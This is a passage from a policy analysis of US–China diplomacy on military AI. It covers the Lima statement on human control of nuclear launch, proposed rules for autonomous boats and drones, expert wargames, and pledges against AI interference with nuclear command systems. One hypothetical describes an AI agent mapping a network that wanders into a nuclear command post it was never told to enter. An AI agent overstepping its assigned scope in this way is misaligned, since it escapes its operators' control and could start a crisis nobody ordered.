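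The two governments also did not agree on inspections, exchanges of information or a date for further talks on the subject. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have an official dialogue on nuclear risks, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the dialogue does not cover AI and nuclear weapons. A year after Lima, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) observed that states had still not defined which specific actions must remain under human oversight.

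### Why Beijing held back

Chinese officials did not publicly explain why they waited until November 2024. When reporters asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed, he told them to ask the Chinese. The main explanations therefore come from analysts:

- **No first use.** Jeremy Chan of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media before the Geneva talks that Beijing might be reluctant because the United States refused to pledge no first use or reduce its stockpile. A rule on who decides would still allow an American president to use nuclear weapons first.
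- **Rules drafted in Washington.** Tong Zhao, a scholar at Carnegie, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China was trying to counter American efforts to set the standards for military AI. He added that China often objected to the term "responsible" as politically charged and lacking objective clarity.
- **Bargaining.** The analysts in The Diplomat argued that the United States had put China in an awkward position by making its own promise first, because Washington could seem to be coaxing China into a rule of its own design. They also thought that export controls on chips might have led China to demand more in return.
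- **Secrecy.** China is secretive about its smaller nuclear force, and a promise about "informing and executing" would invite questions about how its warning data and launch orders travel. This explanation is an inference from China's general secrecy and the Pentagon's complaints about it.

The Lima meeting weakens some of these explanations. Neither government's account mentions an American concession on no first use or the size of the US stockpile. Xi complained about export controls at the meeting, and Sullivan said afterward that the administration would keep them until the end of its term. If Beijing had made any of these issues a condition, it dropped the condition. It may also have been using them to delay a promise it did not mind making.

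The objection to rules drafted in Washington fits the events better. China stayed out of two longer documents with many other signatories, then accepted a short sentence in its own readout after a meeting between equals. Zhao's point about the word "responsible" cannot be the whole explanation, because China used it in its own account of Lima. Chinese delegates had also called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" at the summit in The Hague, according to Camp and Bachman.

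China's preference for the United Nations is also selective. In November 2023, it abstained on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to five. Zhao thought that Beijing preferred the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which work by consensus. China cannot be outvoted in those talks or when it negotiates a bilateral statement.

The narrower wording may have mattered most in getting China to agree. The 2022 promise, the first version of the 2023 declaration and the Seoul document all used the phrase "informing and executing", and China endorsed none of them. Two months after Seoul, it accepted a sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether China asked for the shorter version or the Americans offered it.

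The timing also suited both presidents. Biden was about to leave office, and China stressed in its readout that it wanted a smooth transition to the next administration. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) described months of reported Chinese resistance. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two analysts at CNAS, a Washington research institute, described "a year of grinding diplomacy".

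The public record does not show whether the Brookings–Tsinghua talks helped. The United States did not need them to adopt the principle, since the commission had recommended it in 2021 and the Pentagon had made it policy in 2022. The talks are more likely to have influenced the Chinese side. The Chinese experts accepted human control of the final decision at least seven months before Xi did, and in similarly narrow terms. Their understanding also made humans responsible for the decision, a point the Lima statement omits.

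### Why Washington wanted nothing broader

The United States had already promised more on nuclear weapons than it obtained in Lima, but it refused to go further on conventional weapons. The 2021 commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because governments could not agree on a definition and could not check compliance without short-notice access to the code inside each other's weapons. It also expected that China and Russia would not keep their commitments, so a ban would mainly restrict the United States and its allies, and could divide them if only some joined.

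The commission nonetheless supported a launch promise that it also considered unverifiable, probably because cheating by China would do the United States much less harm than it would under a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States already kept the launch decision with the president, so it would give up nothing by making the promise. If China broke a ban on autonomous weapons, the United States could lack drones or missile defenses that China still had.

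The Biden administration took a similar view in its 2023 declaration, which sought voluntary standards for the careful use of military AI. According to Steene and Jenks, one of the declaration's goals was to preserve states' ability to develop and use the technology. Breaking Defense also noted that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting a binding limit without Congress. A joint statement by the two leaders avoided that problem, but the next president would be free to ignore it. Sullivan said he had received no assurances from Donald Trump's incoming team.

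### Whether it forbade anything

The AI Frontiers commentary objected that neither president would have considered letting AI decide. Sullivan largely conceded this in Lima, saying he did not believe there was an imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, had told Breaking Defense a year earlier that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on the point. The statement did not require Xi or Biden to cancel any known program or change any known procedure.

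Sullivan defended the statement as a place to start. He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas. He thought they could build on a simple principle once they had agreed on it. He did not predict that they would, and said the choice was China's.

The Lima statement can be useful even if neither government planned to break it. Leaders change their minds, and automated retaliation could become more attractive to a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike. If American intelligence found signs that China was building such a system, a president could raise the matter with Xi as a departure from his own words. Chinese officials could do the same if an American administration took up the "dead hand" proposals. Either side would still have to prove what the software did.

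Later official documents are only weak evidence that governments use Lima in this way. In the fiscal 2025 defense act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions. Both texts are closer to the 2022 American promise than to the Lima sentence. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, which resembles Zhang Jun's speech from before Lima.

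## 2021–2025: autonomous craft near rival forces

The Lima meeting produced no rule for the ships, aircraft and drones that American and Chinese forces operate near each other in the western Pacific. In 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, wrecking both aircraft and killing the Chinese pilot, according to The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015).

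Both of those aircraft had crews. Breaking Defense reported that by 2024 the two countries were planning to send fleets of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines into the Pacific. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams ran exercises on accidents with AI-enabled weapons, but they have published no agreed rule for encounters at sea or in the air. The specific proposals for such rules come from American analysts outside the talks and from Colin Kahl, who was leading the American team but wrote in a personal capacity.

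### How a missing crew changes an encounter

If an uncrewed American boat turned sharply toward a Chinese destroyer, the destroyer's captain would have to guess whether someone had ordered the turn, the software had done something its owners did not expect, or a sensor had failed. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe this problem in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They add that it is not entirely new, since a government cannot always tell whether a rival's sailors are following orders. But if the boat has a crew, the captain can at least assume that someone on board knows how the turn looks from the destroyer.

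A crew can also interpret vague orders. Horowitz and Scharre give the example "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which a human officer can apply to a situation nobody foresaw. Programmers must decide in advance what an autonomous boat will do, and they cannot think of every situation. The boat may follow its program perfectly and still alarm the other side, for instance by crossing a disputed border.

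Two sensible programs can also interact badly. In an invented example, a Chinese boat stays within 1 km of any American vessel it follows and speeds up if the gap grows. The American boat speeds up whenever a follower comes within 2 km. Both boats soon reach full speed, though nobody ordered a chase. Horowitz and Scharre note that even fairly simple trading algorithms have interacted in unexpected ways in financial markets.

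Militaries want some craft to keep working without a radio link, but nobody can call them back while the link is down. A boat might continue an attack after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting. Horowitz and Scharre cite a precedent with human forces, the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty because the news had not reached them.

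A craft with no crew is also easier to seize or shoot down. In 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Seizing a crewed vessel would have meant taking prisoners, and Washington would have been under much more pressure to respond. Huang reported in *China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes* that such clashes were becoming more likely because both countries were planning networks of autonomous underwater robots.

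The absence of a crew can also make an incident less dangerous, because the country that loses a drone has no dead sailors to avenge. Nobody has reliable figures for how much removing crews changes the number of incidents or the chance that each one leads to fighting. If each incident became one-fifth as likely to lead to fighting, three times as many incidents would still mean 40% less danger overall, but ten times as many would double it.

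Recent incidents provide little evidence of what difference a crew makes. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, but those drones were not necessarily autonomous. ACLED, an organization that collects data on conflicts, counted three deliberate collisions that damaged vessels in the South China Sea between January 2025 and late May 2026, too few to compare crewed and uncrewed vessels. In May 2026, two CNAS analysts still presented a collision between autonomous ships from two countries as a hypothetical case for Washington and Beijing to discuss.

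### Encounter rules written for crews

The best-known model for managing such encounters is the incidents-at-sea agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years in which their ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it requires the two navies to avoid collisions, keep out of each other's formations, and avoid maneuvers in heavy sea traffic. Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance from the ships they watch. Raynova (2016) explains in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* that ships stay clear of each other by following ordinary international collision regulations.

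China is not a party to that agreement. In January 1998, it signed a separate agreement with the United States to hold regular consultations on military maritime safety. Representatives could discuss uncrewed craft at those meetings, but the 1998 agreement does not set rules for how ships should maneuver.

More practical rules followed in 2014, when nearly two dozen Asia-Pacific countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which is voluntary and includes safety procedures, a communications plan and basic maneuvering instructions (Marshall, 2014, *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines*). That November, the American and Chinese defense ministries signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), which covers encounters between their naval vessels and military aircraft. In 2015, they added rules for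 encounters between aircraft.

Whether these rules cover an uncrewed craft depends partly on what counts as a vessel. The collision regulations apply to every ship that flies either country's flag, and the US Navy has treated some uncrewed boats as vessels for years. Its *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (2008) listed four of them as vessels that could not fully comply with certain provisions because of their construction and purpose. But the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that the drafters of the collision regulations and the law of the sea generally had in mind ships with crews, or at least with a human in the loop. The regulations require a lookout by sight and hearing, and governments could disagree about whether cameras and microphones meet that requirement.

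To count as a warship under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a vessel needs a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Warships have sovereign immunity, so other countries may not board or seize them. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary from SCSPI, a Beijing research group that tracks American military activity near China, objects to an American handbook that treats maritime drones as warships. The US would have a stronger complaint about a seizure like the one in 2016 if the captured drone counted as a warship.

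Lawyers have not resolved this. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that the convention does not define "vessel" or "ship", so countries use their own definitions. The meaning of "manned" is also disputed, according to *From technology to law*, leaving room to argue that operators on shore count as a crew. The Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* suggests that Vietnam, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brunei, which have few or no uncrewed naval craft, might contest the legality of uncrewed warships to protect themselves from better-equipped rivals.

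CUES fits underwater drones especially badly. Yan Yan, a maritime law expert at a Chinese government think tank, told the South China Morning Post after the 2016 seizure that CUES "cannot apply to them at present", though she thought the parties could add an appendix. The 2015 air rules ask pilots to communicate clearly and to avoid rude language and gestures, according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*. A drone may not answer the radio.

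The two governments could extend the existing rules, since the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) lets them change or add annexes by mutual consent. CNAS (2024) recommended doing this for uncrewed systems. It conceded that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, but saw promise in measures that are verifiable and based on familiar safety rules. A War on the Rocks article by the same writers warned that most militaries have little experience with uncrewed craft.

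Tom Shugart, a CNAS scholar, argued that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refuses. This would not constrain Chinese drones, but it could still prevent some accidents, because often only one of two vessels has to turn to avoid a collision.

### An encounter at 30 knots

Suppose an uncrewed American boat and a crewed Chinese patrol ship are 5 km apart and heading straight for each other at 30 knots each. They close at 60 knots, or about 31 meters per second, and would collide in about 160 seconds. Under the collision regulations, both should turn right. If the Chinese captain holds his course because he isn't sure what the boat will do, and the American boat makes an instant 90-degree turn, the result depends on when it turns.

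| When the American boat turns | Distance between the vessels at that time | Closest they come |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5.0 km | 3.5 km |
| After 60 seconds | 3.1 km | 2.2 km |
| After 120 seconds | 1.3 km | 0.9 km |
| Never | – | They collide unless the Chinese ship turns |

A real boat would need time and space to turn, so these distances are somewhat optimistic. An operator on shore might take 60 seconds to notice the ship, study the video and order the turn. If the link failed just before the order went out, the boat's software might wait another minute for the link to return before turning by itself. By then the Chinese captain would have watched a silent boat come straight at him for two minutes and would have about 40 seconds left to avoid it or shoot.

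The existing rules would help if the boat's designers had programmed it to follow them without an operator. Otherwise, nobody could carry them out if the link failed.

### The CNAS proposals

Horowitz and Scharre, as analysts outside the talks, proposed several measures for encounters like this. They presented these as ideas to examine and did not advocate any particular one.

Their main proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled partly on the 1972 agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave in the air and at sea. It could also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultations between the militaries and a hotline to use during an incident. The two navies might agree, for example, that an uncrewed boat must turn away at least 3 km from a crewed warship, even if it loses contact with its operator. If a boat came closer, the warship's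 captain would then know that it had malfunctioned or that somebody wanted it to approach.

This kind of rule is easier to check than most limits on AI. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other countries can see what a craft does even though they cannot inspect its code. They compare the rule to prize law, the old European rules on when a warship or privateer could stop and seize another ship. Those rules suited captains who had to act alone because they were far from their governments.

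Prize law also shows how such rules can fail. During the First World War, submarines could not follow it without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the warring states eventually turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that a boat must keep 3 km away would barely hinder it in peacetime unless its mission is to follow ships closely. But if the boat always gives way, a Chinese captain could drive it out of an area by sailing at it. The agreement would therefore have to restrict the crewed ship too, just as the 1972 agreement restricted both navies.

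A country could also declare on its own that its autonomous boats will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. Horowitz and Scharre argue that if every country did this, the result could be stable, because no boat would start the shooting. That stability would depend on software that reliably recognizes an attack. If one boat mistook a signal flare for gunfire and shot back, the other would correctly detect an attack and return fire. Each government could then claim that its boat had fired second.

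A country could use markings such as paint, lights, flags or a radio signal to show how autonomous a craft is. Militaries already communicate this way, as when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath. But a light on a boat, unlike visible missiles, is not proof. A navy might mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous so that other ships would give it more room.

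Even an honest marking could confuse people. In the encounter above, the boat would switch from remote control to autonomous operation when the link failed, so its light would have to change at that moment. The Chinese captain would have to notice the change and know what the software was likely to do next. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and an outside observer would know even less about them.

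Off-limits areas would exclude autonomous craft entirely, a version of the AI-free zones that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had discussed. Horowitz and Scharre suggest demilitarized zones, airliner routes, places where territorial claims overlap, and other countries' exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. They concede that countries might not agree to stay out of the most dangerous places because doing so could weaken a territorial claim or a claim to freedom of navigation.

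Like an AI-free zone, an off-limits area near China would restrict American forces more than Chinese ones. A ban in other countries' economic zones would at least keep Chinese craft away from parts of the Japanese and Philippine coasts, but those craft could still operate freely in China's own zone. Horowitz and Scharre think off-limits areas would work best where countries already agree that a place is in dispute and have safety arrangements for it.

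### Kahl's proposals

Kahl's suggestions appear in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), which came from a Brookings–Tsinghua exchange. Members of both delegations each wrote a separate contribution. Kahl presented his suggestions as "possible avenues to explore", and two of them concern encounters between the US and Chinese militaries.

The first is advance notice of peacetime exercises involving AI, such as those with drone swarms (groups of drones that coordinate their movements through software). Afterward, the military that held the exercise would tell the other what it had learned about safety. If the United States announced that 200 drones would fly in a certain area on Tuesday morning, a Chinese radar operator who saw 200 objects there would have an explanation other than an attack. China and the United States already have a model for this in a second memorandum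 they signed in 2014, on notifying each other of major military activities, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*.

Advance notice is easy to give, but it covers only what a military chooses to announce. It would not help the other side interpret a lone American boat on patrol, and an attacker could use an announced exercise as cover. In the same exchange, Sun Chenghao, a participant from Tsinghua, proposed broader measures, including advance notice of deployments and reports after operations. The United States would find these harder to accept if they applied to patrols near China.

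Kahl's second idea is a mutual pledge that a person must affirmatively authorize any use of weapons, including by AI-enabled craft, in peacetime and routine encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a surveillance plane or a ship follows a rival's ship. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require this. Boats could still steer themselves under the pledge, so it would prevent an automatic shot but not a collision.

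The pledge would also have to specify what counts as authorization. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters per second would cover 5 km in about 17 seconds, so a destroyer may need defensive guns that fire automatically. If switching the guns to automatic mode counts as authorization, the crew can defend the ship, but a commander could approve an autonomous boat's shots in the same way before it leaves port. If a person must approve each shot, the pledge would restrict the boat much more, but it may put the destroyer at risk. The governments could solve this by exempting defense against incoming missiles.

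A link failure brings out a conflict between this pledge and the declaration about firing back.

| Measure | While the link works | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Existing encounter rules, if they cover the boat | The operator turns the boat and answers the radio | The software has to make the turn, and nobody may answer |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | The boat turns at the agreed distance | The boat makes the same turn by itself |
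| Marking | The signal shows that a person is steering | The signal has to change |
| Off-limits area | The operator keeps the boat out | The boat has to find its own way out |
| Notice of exercises | The captain expects the boat only if it belongs to an announced exercise | No change |
| Declaration never to fire first | The boat can fire back | The boat can fire back by itself |
| Kahl's pledge, if a person must approve each shot | The operator can approve a shot | The boat cannot fire, even in self-defense |

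Under the strict version of Kahl's pledge, China could disarm an American boat by jamming its radio link and then seize it. The United States might accept that risk in peacetime, since it would lose equipment but no sailors. Under the declaration, the boat could defend itself, but a software error could kill Chinese sailors. A commander most concerned with keeping the boat would prefer the declaration, while a president most concerned with avoiding a crisis would probably prefer Kahl's pledge.

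The pledge would be as hard to verify as an AI-free zone, but it could still affect what happens after an incident. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship by mistake, Beijing would have to either admit breaking the pledge or claim that an officer had ordered the shot. Claiming an order would be more provocative, so the pledge would give China a reason to admit the error, and a stronger reason to prevent it.

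Sun's position was close to Kahl's but looser. He wrote that a human should be in or on the loop when a military identifies targets for lethal operations, so a person who can only stop the machine might be enough. He also shared the worry that human approval can become a formality. Qian Xiao, the other Chinese contributor, called for both countries to define red lines and keep official channels open during crises. Sun and Xiao were responding to an essay by Melanie Sisson of Brookings on ranking the risks, so their replies do not show whether the Chinese team would accept Kahl's pledge.

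### The dialogue's scenario exercises

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams also practiced responding to accidents. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios and described them at the 2025 Brookings webinar. The teams began with simple written hypotheticals, including the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons. Later they moved on to disinformation, longer military campaigns and the connection between AI and nuclear use. Each side wrote some of the scenarios.

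When they met in person, the participants played games in teams that mixed Americans and Chinese. The players had to deal with the risk that a mistake by an AI-enabled system in a conventional war would lead to unintended escalation. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake, because she wanted the players to think about a danger they shared. She said the games made difficult subjects easier for the teams to discuss.

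Lu Chuanying, who took part in the games, recalled that nobody wanted the situation to get out of control and that almost everyone emphasized keeping a human in the loop. Afterward, he thought that AI could give commanders better information faster but could also create uncertainty that leads to escalation. His account suggests that experts from both countries react similarly to the same accident, at least in private.

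The games are much weaker evidence about how a real encounter would go. The players knew the scenario was about an accident, but a captain facing a silent boat has to work out whether he is seeing one. He also knows whose boat it is, whereas Schneider hid the countries' identities. This made the conversation easier but removed the suspicion that makes such encounters dangerous. The players were also experts in a discussion rather than officers with 40 seconds to decide.

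Schneider thought the exercises were useful for finding dangerous situations and ways to avoid them, and for revealing where the teams disagreed or misunderstood each other. She did not claim that they predicted the future. Writing the scenarios was also informative, because the Americans and the Chinese chose different dangers. She did not say which ones each team chose, although that would help outsiders judge which limits the two governments might accept.

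### Why the two militaries held back

While the experts were working through hypothetical accidents, the Pentagon was trying to raise the risks of military AI in official talks. Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the Pentagon twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing those risks, and that both times the Chinese military refused to put the subject on the agenda. Allen, who is not the John Allen who led the American team in 2020, was then director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The second attempt was at the 2021 Defense Policy Coordination Talks. In his testimony to a congressional commission, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Allen said that he gave a presentation there on preventing unintentional engagements and escalation, and that the Chinese officers would not discuss it.

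Allen's account is firsthand but comes from one side, and he does not report any reason the Chinese officers gave. He suspects China gained a good reputation by publicly calling for talks on military AI and had little incentive to accept the drawbacks of holding them, especially since the United States already published much about its own safety work. He also thinks only the Chinese military can discuss these matters with authority, because it belongs to the Communist Party and does not answer to the foreign ministry.

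Despite the refusals, not every Chinese officer opposed the idea. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, publicly called for more rules between the two militaries, including on AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Horowitz and Scharre took this as a sign that cooperation might be possible. But Zhou was writing an essay for foreign readers and did not set the agenda for official talks.

Long before AI became an issue, Beijing opposed encounter rules for years because they would suggest that China and the United States were adversaries, like the Americans and Soviets, according to a news summary from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Beijing changed its mind in the year or so before the 2014 memorandum, when both governments recognized that they could not settle their legal differences but could not let accidental encounters derail the relationship.

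Chinese officers also argue that safety rules make it easier for the United States to patrol near China. They say the patrols cause the danger, and that American forces can best avoid collisions by staying away. The argument has some force, since a government that worries less about accidents may send more patrols. It could apply even more to uncrewed craft, which the United States can send without risking sailors. But the patrols were happening before there were detailed rules, and Chinese crews also benefit from avoiding collisions. The argument is stronger against rules that treat close surveillance as normal than against a rule about what a boat must do when it loses its link.

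Beijing has also interrupted safety talks to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended the policy talks, the talks on maritime safety and contacts between regional commanders, according to The Washington Times (2023). The policy talks resumed in early 2024. The U.S. Air Force's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* says they had last taken place in September 2021. An incidents agreement that relied on those channels for consultation could lose them when tension was highest.

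American opposition to a naval incidents agreement with China also predates autonomous craft. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* objects that such an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's status and that the two countries interpret the law of the sea in incompatible ways. It adds that most harassment of American ships comes from Chinese law enforcement vessels, fishing boats and cargo ships, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Similarly, if rules on uncrewed boats applied only to naval craft, China could avoid them by moving the boats to its coast guard.

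The US Navy and Air Force also have a strong reason to resist limits on uncrewed craft, which they are counting on in a war over Taiwan. Skeptics fear that any agreement on military AI would constrain the United States more than China, a fear that makes most sense for off-limits areas near China. Kahl's pledge covers only peacetime and routine encounters, so it would not stop uncrewed craft from firing autonomously in a war. Commanders might still worry that crews trained under the pledge would be slow to give the software more freedom when war began, or that people would disagree about when peacetime had ended.

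Earlier agreements also give both militaries reason to doubt that new rules would achieve much. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that air and naval incidents continued after the agreements of 1998 and 2014. China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted that they would, because the memorandum left the underlying disagreements in place. Nobody knows how many incidents the rules prevented, so the later incidents do not prove that the rules failed. They do show that rules cannot stop a pilot whose commanders want him to fly dangerously close.

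IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written by analysts outside the unofficial talks, recommends adapting three existing channels to deal with military AI: the 1998 consultations, the policy talks and the defense hotline. The two countries would notify each other of AI incidents and consult afterward. The proposal would not limit either country's weapons, but it would require the Chinese military to discuss military AI, which, by Allen's account, it had twice refused to do.

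## 2025–2026: limits on AI inside and against nuclear command systems

In his reply to Sisson, Kahl proposed that the United States and China supplement the Lima statement with a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. The proposal was on the same list as his suggestions for routine encounters. Tsinghua posted Qian Xiao's reply to Sisson on November 18, 2025. Neither team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has publicly adopted the pledge.

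### Four phases of a crisis

Sisson divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases. In the initiation phase, an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. The action phase is what the other country can observe, such as a satellite going silent. The effect phase covers the deaths and damage that follow. In the response phase, the harmed country may limit the damage, fight back or retaliate. If it uses AI to do so, those systems can fail too and make the crisis worse.

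If a Chinese early-warning satellite stopped transmitting during a standoff over Taiwan, the cause in Sisson's scheme could be an error in the satellite's own software, natural interference, deliberate American jamming, or an American program that went beyond its instructions. Chinese officers would see the same loss of signal in each case and might have to respond before they knew the cause.

Sisson offers three ways for governments to rank which causes to regulate first: by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of scenarios that could lead to a crisis, or by how soon the technology will be ready. She concedes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability. Sun prefers to start with technology close to deployment while watching for immature technology that might suddenly come into use. These methods could set an agenda, but they do not determine what the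 two countries should forbid.

### Kahl's pledge against AI interference

The formal commitment that the Carnegie–SIIS teams examined in 2021 would have banned hacking into the core of a nuclear command system for any purpose and with any tool. Kahl's pledge would ban only interference that uses AI. It would not forbid an American spy from copying data from a Chinese command network without disrupting it, or a hacker from shutting the network down with code written by hand.

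Kahl's pledge may be broader in another respect, because it is not limited to intrusions into computer networks, as the 2021 commitment was. Sisson's categories include physical destruction, so an AI-guided drone that destroyed a warning radar might count as interference. Kahl did not define "interfere" or "use AI", but he suggested that the two governments agree on what disruption and destruction mean, which they would have to do for the pledge to be clear.

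American officials might find this pledge easier to accept than the 2021 proposal because it would leave most spying and some cyberattacks unrestricted. For the same reason, it would give China less. Chinese experts in the Carnegie–SIIS talks thought the United States was stronger in cyberspace, and the pledge would not cover the older tools behind that advantage. Sun and Xiao did not comment on the pledge in their replies.

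There is some reason to single out AI. Christopher Ford, who performed the duties of the State Department's top arms control official in 2020, thinks it could make attacks on nuclear command systems more effective (Ford 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). He assumes such attacks probably remain an option. He recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff created a special unit in 1982–83 that explored jamming Soviet communications networks and injecting signals into them as part of a strategy against Soviet missile submarines.

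Chinese analysts have similar fears. *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, published in the Washington-based Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, describes their concern that AI could find weaknesses in nuclear systems and rewrite malware to avoid detection. In 2021, analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argued that an AI-enabled attack could paralyze a nuclear system so quickly that pressure to fire would increase. They thought the danger would be greatest for a country that launches on warning, since its leaders would have little time to work out who was responsible.

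Each side would presumably also use AI to detect such attacks. Ford points out that a false alarm could cause leaders to fire because they feared losing the ability to, while a missed attack could bring strategic defeat. Kahl's pledge would not restrict software that a country uses to protect its own networks. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which Kahl co-wrote, recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities to improve defense.

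### What counts as using AI

Suppose an American team wants to shut down a Chinese relay station that carries warning data. One member uses an AI model to find a flaw in the station's software. Another writes the attack code by hand, and once inside, the code follows a fixed list of instructions. The team has broken the pledge if any use of AI counts, but not if only the code's behavior inside the station counts, even though the attack disables the relay in both cases.

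The first rule would eventually cover almost every cyberattack if AI spreads through nearly all military and civilian systems, as Kahl himself expects. The second would leave a large loophole. Chinese investigators would also struggle to apply either rule, since the code they found might not show how the Americans had discovered the flaw.

The governments could drop the reference to AI and forbid interference by any means. That would be clearer, but it would revive the 2021 American objection to giving up tools that could limit China's ability to escalate in a war.

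Although Kahl did not propose this version, they could also focus on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across networks with little or no supervision. An agent sent to map a Chinese electricity company might follow a connection into a nuclear command post it was never told to enter. Shanahan warns that keeping advanced agents from doing forbidden things will be much harder than directing them toward a task. Requiring a person to approve each new network would slow such an operation, but a military would have its own reason to follow the rule, because the agent could otherwise start a crisis nobody ordered.

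The boundary around the nuclear command system is also unclear. Nuclear and conventional systems share so much equipment that Sun thought trying to separate them might be impractical or even counterproductive. He wanted better ways to judge, as events unfold, whether a system failure or activation has a nuclear purpose.

Entanglement also lets AI cause a nuclear crisis from outside the nuclear command system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines an AI system with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that track targets for conventional weapons. If the satellites also support nuclear forces, their owner could see the attack as a strategic threat. Ford thinks AI used where conventional war and nuclear deterrence meet could be much riskier than AI within nuclear command. Software that picks targets to win the conventional fight may choose a command post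 that human planners would have spared for fear of escalation. The Lima statement would not apply to such a strike, and Kahl's pledge would apply only if interference were taken to include conventional attacks.

### AI at each step of nuclear command

Sun has written more about the AI that each country puts into its own system. In his chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), he called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic" and said both countries should consider AI's possible benefits. He proposed breaking nuclear weapons systems and conflict scenarios into steps, so that the two countries could find red lines they both accept.

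The table does this for six steps. In the table, "US policy" means the American promise to keep a human in the loop for critical steps, which is broader than the Lima statement.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima statement cover it? | Who would restrict or bar it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Distinguish a missile's heat from reflected sunlight | No | US policy requires a human if the step is critical |
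| Fusing data | Combine satellite and radar signals and flag contradictions | No | US policy requires a human if the step is critical |
| Assessing an attack | Estimate whether the warning is real | No | US policy, if critical; Sun would require a human in or on the loop |
| Drafting options | Suggest targets and estimate civilian deaths | No | US policy, if critical; Sun would require a human in or on the loop |
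| Authorizing use | Decide to launch | Yes | Both governments would bar it; Ford sees a possible exception in an all-out nuclear war |
| Sending orders | Route an order around damaged links | No | US policy, if critical; Sun would require a human in or on the loop; Shanahan would not let AI replace human judgment |

The decision itself is the only step from which anyone in these sources proposes to bar AI completely. Sun would require nuclear command to "adhere to strict" arrangements with a human in or on the loop. He would gradually let some surveillance and logistics systems operate without a human, provided they were reliable and people could trace their actions. An early-warning satellite is both a surveillance system and part of nuclear command, so it isn't clear which rule would apply to it.

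Sun's rule is broader than the Lima statement because it covers more steps, but it may be looser on the launch decision. If a human is only on the loop, software could start a launch that would go ahead unless an officer cancelled it. Sun probably didn't intend this, since he also called human control of nuclear weapons a clear red line. The two governments could remove the ambiguity by requiring a human in the loop for launch and allowing a human on the loop only for earlier steps.

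### Drafting options for the president

Using AI to draft strike options is the most contested step. Ford believes a president facing an incoming attack has a limited set of prepared strike packages and only minutes to ask for changes. If the president wanted to spare certain targets, AI might quickly work out a new plan and estimate the civilian casualties. Ford thinks this could help the president exercise moral judgment.

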